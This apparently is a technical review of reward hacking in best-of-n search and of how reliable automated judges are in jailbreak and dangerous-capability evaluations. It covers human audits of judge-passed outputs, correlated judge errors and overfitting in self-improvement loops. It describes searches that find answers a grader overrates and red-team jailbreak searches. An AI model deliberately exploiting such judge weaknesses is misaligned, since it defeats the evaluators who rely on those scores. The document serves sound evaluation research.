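Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case describes real ones. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality. They acknowledge that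 OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails.

Later results favor the explanation based on dependence. Gui and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model on programming problems and found that selecting by its score lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a fall in the true score just because her judge's scores have a thin tail. She needs gold labels to see which answers in that tail are good.

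### What average error can guarantee

A judge's average error on unselected answers gives only a loose limit on how far a search can go wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit in terms of coverage, which measures how readily the model produces the answers we want. Let π be the model's distribution over answers y, and π* that of an ideal system. Coverage is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the ideal system's answers. If workable plans are 1% of the model's output, and the ideal system produces only those plans, in the same relative proportions, the ratio is 100 for each plan, so coverage is 100. Higher coverage means that good answers are rarer in the model's output.

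Regret is the ideal system's average gold score minus that of the best-of-n winner. Let C be coverage, R the maximum score and ε the judge's root-mean-square error on unselected answers. Once n is large enough relative to C, and up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as the search becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because the search finds more of the judge's mistakes. An answer can't win unless one of the n attempts produces it, so its probability of winning is at most n times its probability of being produced in a single attempt. The mean squared error among winners is therefore at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n, which gives the second term its form.

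On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge with a root-mean-square error of half a point would be excellent. Even for this judge, the second term is 10 points at 400 attempts, which is the full range of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. At 100 attempts, the worst case is a judge that overrates one answer in a hundred by 5 points and scores the rest exactly. Its root-mean-square error is also half a point, and a search of 100 attempts includes at least one overrated answer 63% of the time.

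The problem is most serious for rare abilities, because finding a good answer takes a larger n. Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method that relies on the judge can guarantee a regret below ¼·ε√C. If one plan in a thousand is workable and the judge's error is 0.3 points, this bound is 2.4 points. These results describe worst cases over all judges with a given average error, and a real judge may do much better. But they show that a low average error on ordinary answers does not rule out a fall in the true score.

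### Experiments that vary the budget

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* distinguishes four shapes for the gold score: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a decline from the start. The paper asserts that the curve turns at most once for any bounded gold score, but a judge whose ranking gets better, worse and better again toward the top can produce two turns. HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the best budget, uses true scores as well as proxy scores, so it can't replace human labels.

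The clearest falls come from small reward models. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per prompt and simulated searches by resampling from them. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) rose at first and then fell as the number of answers searched grew. At 8,192 answers from the Phi-3-Mini model, the reported lift over a single answer was −5.6%. With each of three larger reward models, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the lift at 8,192 answers was positive on all three benchmarks, ranging from 4% to 42%. These figures compare only a single answer with 8,192, so the gold score may have peaked somewhere in between.

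Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found larger falls with OASST, using up to 512 answers from Llama 3.2 3B. They also tried selecting answers without using the reward. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then selected the answer with the smallest prediction error, which is roughly the most typical one.

| Task | Accuracy by reward, best budget | By reward, 512 answers | By typicality, 512 answers |
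|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

The first column is slightly too high because it reports the best of several noisy averages, but this can't explain the drops on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. The last column is good evidence that the reward model's worst errors are at the top of its ranking. Choosing the most typical of 512 answers worked better on all three tasks than choosing the one with the highest reward, even though the network had seen only GSM8K answers in training. Yu and colleagues focused on OASST partly because it demonstrates the problem well, so their results don't show how common such falls are.

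The widest survey, by Gui and colleagues, suggests that the true score rarely rises and then falls over short searches. It covered 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. That was Eurus-RM-7B on programming problems, where accuracy was highest with two answers and 5.9 points lower with 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on the same problems from the start. One of them, Nemotron, had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent such losses.

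A grader's input can also determine whether the gold score falls. Gui and colleagues had the reward model Tulu-3 8B score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy did not clearly fall when the model was given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at four answers and was 6 points lower at 256. Accuracy did not clearly fall when the question was hidden but the usual chat format was kept, so the change in format may have caused the drop. An evaluator who checks her judge with one prompt template and searches with another could therefore miss a fall.

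In one robotics experiment, the true score lagged and may sometimes have fallen. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a robot-control model propose between 1 and 75 short sequences of actions at each decision. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and selected one. They deliberately introduced one of three kinds of simulator error: noise in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times under each condition.

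Across all tasks and errors, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 43.8% with one proposal to 47.0% with 75. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8%. The errors removed nearly half the gain but did not reverse it. With noisy object positions alone, the share barely rose, from 43.8% to 44.5%.

The falls appear in smaller groups. For one set of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75. For a single task, handing over a soda, it fell from 50% at 5 proposals to 10% at 75, which is a change from five successes in ten runs to one. Khattar and colleagues say they chose these examples because they show more of the effect, and the worst-looking of many small groups will usually look worse than it is. The falls may be real, but the pooled result is more reliable.

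A separate count supports the idea that search finds errors the verifier misses. Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that rejects every action the simulator predicts to be unsafe, and took the best of the first n proposals from the same recorded decisions. The number of unsafe actions this rule selected rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75.

### When a filter comes before the score

Evaluators sometimes use two graders in sequence, for example a classifier that removes refusals and a judge that ranks the remaining answers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes such a pair in a system that filters answers for safety and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. The paper distinguishes contamination, the unsafe answers that the filter lets through, from amplification, the extra chance of selection that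 the reward model gives those answers.

Suppose 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system returns one of them at least 63% of the time with 100 attempts and 99% of the time with 500. The filter and the reward model could both still have tiny average errors, because they misjudge so few answers. In language-model experiments, Wachi and colleagues found that the chance of an unsafe answer outranking all the safe ones grew with the number of attempts and drove the rise in unsafe selections. Similarly, a precise refusal filter would be little help to the evaluator if her judge gives high scores to the few refusals the filter misses.

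Wachi and colleagues also show that a less greedy rule limits amplification. If the rule's coverage relative to the filtered answers is at most C, and a fraction κ of those answers is unsafe, the unsafe share of its selections exceeds κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)). With κ at 1% and C at 2, the unsafe share can't exceed 11% at any budget. But a less greedy rule can't remove the contamination, and an evaluator trying to find the most a model can do has a reason to use a greedier one.

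### Average scores and win rates

Most of the results so far report an average, either the mean gold score or the share of selected answers that are right. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that this is often the wrong measure. When people only compare answers, their choices don't determine how much better a gold score of 6 is than a 5. The paper therefore uses the win rate, which is the probability that the selected answer beats a random answer from the same model, with ties counted as half. It measures the judge's error similarly, by how often the judge disagrees with the gold ranking about a random pair of answers. Block also worked on the studies by Huang and by Yu.

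With these measures, they prove that best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal in general when measured by average score. The two results are compatible because a win rate ignores the size of a loss. Suppose the gold scores of typical answers are spread evenly between 4 and 6. A short search finds an answer that scores 5.5, which beats 75% of them. A long search finds an answer that scores 6 in 85% of cases and one that scores 0 in the other 15%. The long search therefore raises the win rate from 75% to 85% but lowers the average score from 5.5 to 5.1.

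Using the win rate doesn't remove the problem, however. Sriraman and Block say that best-of-n still selects worse answers by this measure when n is too large, and human raters in the original experiments also turned against overoptimized summaries. Sriraman and Block's measure of error, the fraction e of random pairs that the judge gets wrong, guarantees little over a long search. No answer wins with more than n times its original probability, so the judge can get up to a fraction ne of the winner's comparisons wrong. With five attempts, a judge that is right about 80% of random pairs could be wrong about all of the winner's comparisons.

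For the evaluator's question, the two measures mostly agree. If the gold score records only whether a plan would work, and the success rate is p for selected plans and q for random ones, the win rate is ½ + (p − q)/2, which rises and falls with p. The measures diverge only when experts give graded scores. A win rate could then mislead her in the other direction. If 95% of her model's answers are refusals that experts rank last, any other answer has a win rate above 95%, even if its instructions would fail. She should choose the gold measure based on what she intends to claim, before seeing how it changes with the budget.

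### Fresh scoring with the same blind spot

On the noise view, even a large gap is easy to repair, because the evaluator can rescore the winner on data not used to select it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how this can fail. They study organizations that use a predictive model to choose between options, such as which city to send a refugee to, and then use a model to estimate how much the choices helped. Careful analysts split their data and fit one model to make the choices and another to evaluate them. This removes the bias if each model's errors are only random.

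If both models have the wrong functional form, they tend to be wrong in the same places, and neither collecting more data nor splitting it helps. A more flexible model can avoid this, but it usually needs regularization, which pulls its estimates toward a default value where data are scarce. Both models then overrate any unfamiliar option that is worse than the default, and optimization selects for those options. Bastani and colleagues construct examples in which the spurious gain is arbitrarily large even though the models are accurate and stable on the original data and the analyst has split the sample.

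Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement in a world where no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of real placement. The simulation shows that the method can produce an estimate of that size when there is no gain. It doesn't show that the published gains were false, and after Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the teams produced new estimates without a predictive model to establish its gains.

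A second judge used for the final scoring may repeat the first judge's errors, since two language models with similar training may both overrate the same unusual answers. Their agreement on ordinary answers is little reassurance, because the search has moved away from those. Rescoring with a model removes the luck in the first score, but only new gold labels also remove the shared error. Bastani and colleagues likewise accept estimates based on real outcomes that the optimizer has not seen.

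### Foreseeing a fall from labelled answers

Gold labels are expensive, so it matters whether a small number of them is enough to predict a fall in the true score. Gui and colleagues propose a statistic called tail excess, which is the average gold score of the answers the judge ranks highest minus the average gold score of all answers. A negative value means the judge's top-ranked answers are worse, on average, than answers drawn at random.

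They tested it on the same 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each, they computed the tail excess of the top four answers out of 32 on half of the prompts. If it was negative, they capped the number of answers at whatever worked best on that half, then measured the effect on the other half. Tail excess was negative in six combinations, all on programming problems, where the cap improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 answers. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests in all, and a cap clearly helped in nine.

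Tail excess separated those nine tests from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. This partly contradicts the worst-case theory, since it suggests that in practice a judge that is unreliable at the top of its score range often ranks badly elsewhere too. A statistic based only on the spread of the scores had an AUC of 0.355, worse than chance.

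Two limits matter for dangerous abilities. The first, described earlier, is that the labels provide no evidence about budgets larger than the pool they came from.

The other limit is the number of labels. Gui and colleagues used tasks that a computer can check, so labelling took little effort. Suppose 20% of random answers are real successes but only 10% of the judge's top answers are. Labelling 100 of each would give a difference of about two standard errors. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the same confidence would take about 1,200 of each. A small labelled sample can therefore reveal this kind of drop for abilities that the model shows fairly often, but is unlikely to for those it shows once in a hundred attempts.

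None of these studies varied the search budget with a prompted judge on dangerous tasks and had experts check the winners, so whether the gold score falls in that setting is still open. An evaluator could test this for her own judge with a paired comparison. She would choose two budgets in advance, say 30 and 300 attempts, and generate 300 attempts at each of about 150 tasks. For each task, experts who can't see the judge's scores would grade the winner of the first 30 attempts and the winner of all 300, which requires at most 300 gradings. If the difference between the two grades has a standard deviation of 3 points, an average fall of half a point would be about two standard errors. Grading one random attempt per task as well would show whether the search had helped at all. The experts would also record whether each plan would work, because the average score can fall while the share of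 workable plans rises.

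## How many judged successes survive human checking?

No published study seems to have had people check search results at every budget from one attempt to thousands. In several safety evaluations, though, people have checked outputs that a judge passed, and the share that survived ranges from about a fifth to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences in what the judges were grading, so an evaluator can't assume that any one of these figures applies to her own search.

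### The largest audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* most closely matches the evaluator's situation. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, and ran five search methods, including best-of-n, against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. StrongREJECT, a language model trained to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, graded every output, and people labelled outputs it scored above 0.5. They used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, where 3 or higher counted as harmful.

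People judged 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs harmful, or 22%, so almost four in five of the judge's passes were false. This split is a reconstruction, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, and describes the two classes as fairly balanced. But it also reports that the number of outputs falls at each step of the scale from harmless to harmful, which is impossible if 78% were harmful. It gives the total number of labels as 6,442 in one place, and the average accuracy of the judges as both 57% and 53%.

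The 22% is an average over a mixture of methods and models that the researchers chose for labelling, so it doesn't describe any single search. It could also be too generous for our evaluator, because the labels measure compliance rather than whether a plan would work. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT rejected, so the audit can't show how many of them were real successes.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful. They measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, for which 0.5 is chance. For the judge JailJudge and the target model Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the search method. The lowest figure came from the method that used a judge's verdicts as its reward.

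The paper concludes that judges do little better than chance, but all the outputs they graded had already passed StrongREJECT. That filter removed most of the plain refusals, which nearly any judge would grade correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on everything a model produces. It is very relevant to an evaluator who plans to regrade her winners with a second judge, because those winners have also passed a first one.

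### Longer optimization without more harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tracked human ratings during several searches. Later outputs were no more harmful than earlier ones, and the judges' scores and accuracy didn't consistently rise either.

This comes closest to a hand-checked sweep of search budgets, but it doesn't rule out that longer searches found more real successes. People labelled only outputs that the first judge had passed, so a flat line means that the share of real successes among the passes stayed about the same. If a search raises the number of passes from 2 to 10 in every 100 responses, and half are real throughout, the line will stay flat while the number of real successes rises from 1 to 5. The paper's appendix similarly suggests that optimization mainly gets past a model's refusals and doesn't make its compliant answers more harmful.

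A flat line is mild evidence against the view that evaluator search follows the reward-model curve, because under that view the share of judged successes that are real should eventually fall. But the test is weak because the judges' scores hardly rose, so these searches may never have done much to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

### An audit that found less inflation

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* whether repeated sampling finds more harmful responses or only more of the judge's mistakes. They also used StrongREJECT and 100 HarmBench requests, and two of their four target models appear in the later audit. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent.

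In a study by Beyer and colleagues, two people labelled 400 responses that the judge had passed. Some came from tests that drew a single response per request, and 59% of those were real successes. The rest came from runs where the judge passed only one of many responses, chosen because a run with a single pass is the most likely to be a false success. The share of real successes in this group was only slightly lower, at 54%.

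Beyer and colleagues then corrected their reported success rates. With 50 responses per request, no rate fell by more than 3 percentage points. For one method against Gemma 3 1B, the rate fell from 73% to 70%. If a run's only pass is real 54% of the time, a drop this small implies that about one successful run in ten had a single pass and most had several. A run with several passes is a false success only if all of them are false. They conclude that false positives often affect repeated sampling less than single responses.

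Their corrected figures have problems too. They say they multiplied the single-response rates by the precision of 59%, but the printed results imply a multiplier of about 79%. For example, a rate of 71% became 57% when it should have become 42%. One of the corrected rates for 50 responses is higher than the uncorrected rate, but correcting for false positives can't raise a rate. The error in the single-response figures makes the advantage of repeated sampling look smaller than it should, so it doesn't undermine the main conclusion.

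More seriously, nobody labelled the runs with several passes, so Beyer and colleagues had to calculate how likely each was to contain a real success. The small corrections depend on those runs.

### Two corrections for two claims

The calculation starts from the judge's precision, π. If each pass has the same independent chance π of being real, the chance that at least one of K passes is real is

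1 − (1 − π)^K

When a task has a single pass, this chance equals the precision π, so the evaluator can correct her reported success rate by multiplying it by π. The chance rises quickly with more passes. The precisions below are an invented 10%, the 22% from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and the 54% that Beyer and colleagues measured for sole passes.

| Passes for the task (K) | π = 10% | π = 22% | π = 54% |
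|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 54% |
| 3 | 27% | 53% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a single pass from best-of-n was weak evidence of a real success because its precision was low. Beyer and colleagues studied runs in which the precision was moderate and the judge usually passed several responses. These differences largely reconcile the two audits, and both papers favor looking at more than one pass per request.

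An evaluator should use the formula with K only to claim that the model can do the task, because a transcript picked at random from the passes still has only probability π of being a real success.

Correcting for a judge's errors can change which search method looks best. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-n had the highest success rate of the methods before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that such reversals are possible whenever a judge's error rates differ between methods' outputs.

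Suppose one method passes the judge on 90% of requests with a precision of 20%, and another passes on 50% with a precision of 60%. Multiplying pass rate by precision gives 18% and 30%, which reverses the ranking. But if the first method had ten passes for each successful request and the second had one, the formula for K passes would give 80% and 30%, restoring the original ranking. The reversal in the paper is therefore good evidence about a search that stops at its first pass, but weaker evidence about one that collects many.

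### When false passes come in groups

The formula for K passes, like the any-success formulas, becomes inaccurate when false positives cluster on particular tasks. Suppose the judge's passes are real 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average precision is 10%, but with ten passes per task, the average chance of at least one real success is 45% instead of the 65% the formula gives. If all the passes are real on one task in ten and all are false on the rest, the chance is 10% however many passes there are.

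*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives some reason to expect judges' errors to be grouped by request. The judges' accuracy varied considerably between requests, and the researchers raised the average to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement is probably luck, but differences between requests also appeared across several models and search methods. A judge that misjudges a model's typical answer to a request will probably misjudge other versions of that answer too.

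An evaluator can test for grouping by having experts label two random passes from each of, say, 100 tasks. If the precision is 54% for every task, the two labels should match about half the time. If they nearly always match, extra passes on the same task add almost no evidence, and she should multiply by the precision even when a task has dozens of passes.

Neither correction accounts for real successes that the judge rejected. For a single attempt per task, the full correction is

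true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

where recall is the share of real successes that the judge passes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, a different Gao from the one who fitted the reward-model curves, measured both quantities on 596 responses that three people had labelled. A classifier trained for HarmBench had a precision of 84% and a recall of 97%, so its reported rate was too high. Three small language models that he prompted to act as judges had precisions between 81% and 94%, but their recall was only 6%, 17% and 65%.

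These prompted judges would make a model look safer than it is. For the one with 17% recall and 94% precision, a reported rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 54%. Multiplying by precision alone would lower the estimate to 9.4%, worsening the error. All three judges were small open models with a prompt that Yang Gao hadn't tuned, so stronger judges may do much better. His result mainly shows that a judge's errors don't always inflate the score.

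### Why the surviving share varies

Precision depends on how common real successes are. If θ is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of failures that it passes, then

precision = rθ / (rθ + f(1 − θ))

About 45% of the responses in Yang Gao's set were real successes, and his figures imply that the HarmBench classifier passed about 16% of the failures. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall from 84% to 24% if only 5% of responses were real successes, and to 6% if only 1% were. An evaluator testing for a rare ability could therefore use a judge with excellent published precision and still find that nearly all its passes are false.

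But error rates don't carry over reliably either. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. One annotator counted 48 of the responses as real successes. The HarmBench classifier judged 33 responses successful, and 27 of them were real, a precision of 82%. With Yang Gao's error rates and a true success rate of 4.6%, the expected precision would have been about 23%.

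The difference lies in the failures, most of which were easy to recognize. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, and the classifier passed only 0.6% of the failures. It also missed 21 of the 48 real successes, although it had missed under 3% in the other set. For one model, most of the missed successes were responses to requests for misinformation. The two studies used different criteria for success, so some disagreement is inevitable.

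Other evaluators in the same comparison had much lower precision. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged 58 responses successful, but only 13 were real successes. Many of its mistakes were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The two models had similar success rates under the human labels, 4.2% and 5.0%. The moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, and the HarmBench classifier reversed the order.

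A judge can match the human success rate and still mislabel many responses. One of the prompted judges scored responses from 1 to 5, and with a cutoff of 3 its success rate was 4.6%, the same as the human rate. But its agreement with the human labels implies about 16 false passes and 16 misses, which cancelled out in the total. Counting only scores of 5 lowered the rate to 1.3%, so it must have excluded most of the real successes. An evaluator who raises her threshold to reduce false positives may also lose most of the real successes.

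Judges do better when a success leaves evidence they can check. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents, had people compare the judges' verdicts with records of what the agents did. The judge that helped build the dataset was right about 88% of the runs it had counted as successes, and the judge in the final evaluation was right about 96%. In every false positive, the required effect on the system had not occurred.

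*LITMUS* (2026) compared two ways of checking agents in 351 hand-labelled cases. One judge read what the agent wrote, and the other compared snapshots of the computer from before and after the agent acted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with people was 0.918 for the text judge and 0.960 for the snapshot judge. A written laboratory plan leaves no snapshots to compare, so these figures are probably too optimistic for our evaluator.

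High precision is also possible in a large search over text. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models' safeguards with 1,000 randomly assembled configurations and 500 expert-guided ones. They checked their judge against 600 human labels. The judge marked 8 failures as successes and missed 58 real successes, for a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 76%.

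Their headline result is also protected against isolated mistakes by the judge, because it counts a configuration only if it is judged to succeed on more than 75% of the requests in a subject area. The judge passed 2.3% of failures on average, so a configuration with no real successes would qualify only if its false-positive rate were over thirty times higher. That could happen if the judge consistently misjudged the configuration's style of answer, but not through a few chance errors. When an evaluator reports only the best answer to one question, a single error can produce a false success.

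| Audit | Judge | Passes that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | StrongREJECT | 22% |
| Beyer and colleagues, single responses | StrongREJECT | 59% |
| Beyer and colleagues, sole passes | StrongREJECT | 54% |
| Wan and colleagues | OpenAI Moderation | 22% |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 69% |
| Wan and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 82% |
| Yang Gao | HarmBench classifier | 84% |
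| *Defense-as-Skill* | Two judges of agent runs | 88% and 96% |
| Timm and colleagues | Their own judge | 96% |

The 22% and 59% figures both come from the same judge, StrongREJECT. The labelling instructions, models and search methods all differed, and their effects can't be separated using the papers. An evaluator would learn more by labelling 100 random passes from her own search, which would estimate the precision to within about 10 percentage points.

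### Verdicts that change on a second grading

Some of a judge's false passes come from chance variation in its verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how often two safety classifiers changed their verdicts when they graded repeatedly. Counting a success only if ten verdicts all agreed, instead of accepting a single verdict as is usual, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every configuration they tested.

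At a sampling temperature of zero, the judge's ten verdicts were always the same, so the stricter ten-verdict rule changed nothing. At a temperature of 1, the stricter rule made the success rate much lower, in the largest case reducing it from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes this 54-point difference as inflation of single-verdict success rates, but the results section presents it as a fall under the stricter rule.

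The rule would usually reject a real success that the judge passes 90% of the time, because the chance of ten passes in a row is only 35%. Those 54 points therefore don't estimate how many successes were false. Monteuuis and colleagues had no human labels to show which verdicts were right. They also give the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the precision of the percentages is unclear.

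A search usually applies the opposite rule and keeps anything that passes once. Suppose a model produces ten similar bad answers and the judge has a 10% chance of passing each. The chance that at least one passes is 65%. At a temperature of zero, the judge would probably reject all ten, because rejection is the more likely verdict. But it would also always pass a bad answer that it passes 60% of the time at a higher temperature, and regrading at zero would not show that the verdict was uncertain. An evaluator could search at zero, then regrade the winner several times at a higher temperature to see whether the verdict holds.

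Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs from a commercial model. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts, ten times each, to two Claude models at that setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Differences in wording may not change a verdict, but an evaluator should check whether they do.

### Why panels of judges fail together

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that real judges' mistakes are far from independent. If they were independent, adding more judges would solve the problem, because four judges that each wrongly passed 30% of failures would all pass the same failure less than 1% of the time.

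The researchers measured agreement with a score of 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call an output harmful and H is the binary entropy in bits. The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores 0.19. On several requests the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were usually wrong.

They also measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs that all the other judges had graded wrongly. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Part of the drop may come from a shared tendency to call things harmful, which makes judges wrong about the same harmless outputs. Those outputs are still false positives for the evaluator.

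A second judge with such low accuracy can't improve much on the first judge's precision, the share of its passes that are real. Suppose that share is 22%, and the second judge is right 58% of the time, both on real successes and on false ones. Keeping only the outputs that both judges pass would raise precision to 28%.

Requiring a larger panel to be unanimous can also discard most of the real successes. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, only 10 responses passed all eight evaluators. The evaluators disagreed about 112 others. Those included 39 of the 48 real successes, so requiring unanimity would have kept at most 9.

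Disagreement between judges is still useful for choosing which outputs people should label. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman et al., 2026) compared a widely used security scanner's own evaluators with a language-model judge on the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 test categories, and on most responses in six. To decide which was right, Erez and colleagues relied mainly on another language model, which may share the judge's mistakes. People could label the disputed outputs instead, but they should also label some outputs that every judge passed, because disagreement can't reveal errors that all the judges make.

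### Mistakes by the people who check

Human labels are an imperfect gold score too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from a set that other people had already labelled, and rejected 8 of them. In one, the agent was supposed to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it found a phone screenshot.

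A dangerous plan is harder to check than a screenshot. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. They had only one annotator. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted an answer as a success if it gave the steps, even if those steps would fail.

If our evaluator's checkers made mistakes as often as the earlier labellers of those 30 runs, a measured precision of 50% would mean a true precision of about 37%. She can estimate this error by having a specialist who hasn't seen the judge's scores or the earlier labels recheck a random sample of the plans her checkers confirmed.

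## What happens when the search adapts to the judge?

Many evaluators look at the scores, change the prompt or scaffold, and try again, rather than picking the best answer from a fixed batch. Curves measured on independent samples can predict the result of such a search only if this feedback makes little difference.

In the usual loop, the evaluator scores her current configuration on a set of tasks. She, or a language model she uses, proposes a change, and she scores the changed version on the same tasks. If the score rose, she keeps the change, and the next proposal starts from the new version. Otherwise she discards it and tries another.

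In best-of-n, a lucky score affects only the answer that received it, but this loop carries any change that raised the score into every later version. The change may be a real improvement, a phrase that the judge overrates, or something that scored well by luck. The loop also reuses the same tasks, so later versions can fit them more and more closely.

Some researchers have studied loops in which the search adapts to mechanical scores. Their results show how much luck can inflate scores when there is no judge to mislead.

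### Scaffold search with a fresh score each round

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, ran this loop on scaffolds, which they call harnesses. Their agents planned multi-day trips, and a program scored each plan against fixed constraints. In each round, the researchers ran the current scaffold four times on 48 development tasks and gave a summary of the results to a language model, which proposed two edits. They also ran each edited scaffold four times. They used fixed rules to reject edits, for example those that lowered the average score by more than 0.02, and kept the better of the edits that passed.

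They then ran the new scaffold four more times and used the score from those runs, which had not influenced the choice of scaffold, as the baseline for the next round. Rerunning it removed luck in the runs but not any fit to the 48 tasks, because the tasks were the same. To measure that fit, the researchers kept 72 other tasks out of the loop.

The gains were real and also appeared on the held-out tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, started at about 0.16 on both the development and held-out tasks, and its score rose by 0.143 and 0.133 respectively. The 9-billion-parameter version's score rose by 0.056 on the development tasks and 0.119 on the held-out ones.

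Repeated runs limited how much luck could raise the scores. The average over 48 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs. Tian and colleagues calculate that keeping the best of 10 to 30 single-run scores could add at most 0.05 or 0.06 on average, nearly as much as the larger model gained on the development tasks. Averaging four runs halves this limit. They also found that an unchanged scaffold's score could drift by 0.05 between nights, so an evaluator should rerun the baseline alongside the new version instead of reusing an earlier score.

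The summary given to the language model influenced which problems the loop fixed. For the smaller model, the share of runs that ended with the agent repeating actions or running out of steps fell from 64% to 37%. The share that delivered a poor plan for no other visible reason rose from 10% to 28%, as agents that used to get stuck now finished. Tian and colleagues point out that the summary put statistics about the scaffold's own checks first and did not tally the scorer's reasons for marking plans down. If a language-model judge had supplied the feedback, its mistaken criticisms could also have influenced the edits.

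### Luck on reused tasks

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested a self-improvement loop that keeps relying on the scores it used for selection. In each generation, a Qwen model read its current instruction and four examples of its failures, then wrote four new versions. A program scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one. The loop reused the same items for up to 20 generations. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The gold score came from another 600 items that were never used for selection.

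The researchers registered their hypotheses before the main runs. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals improved on the version they were meant to replace. A small selection set can't reliably identify those improvements. At the disagreement rates in these experiments, a difference measured on 16 items has a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points. Suppose a change truly lowers accuracy by 10 points and the measurement has a standard deviation of 10. The loop will accept the change 16% of the time, and when it does, the change will seem to have raised accuracy by about 5 points.

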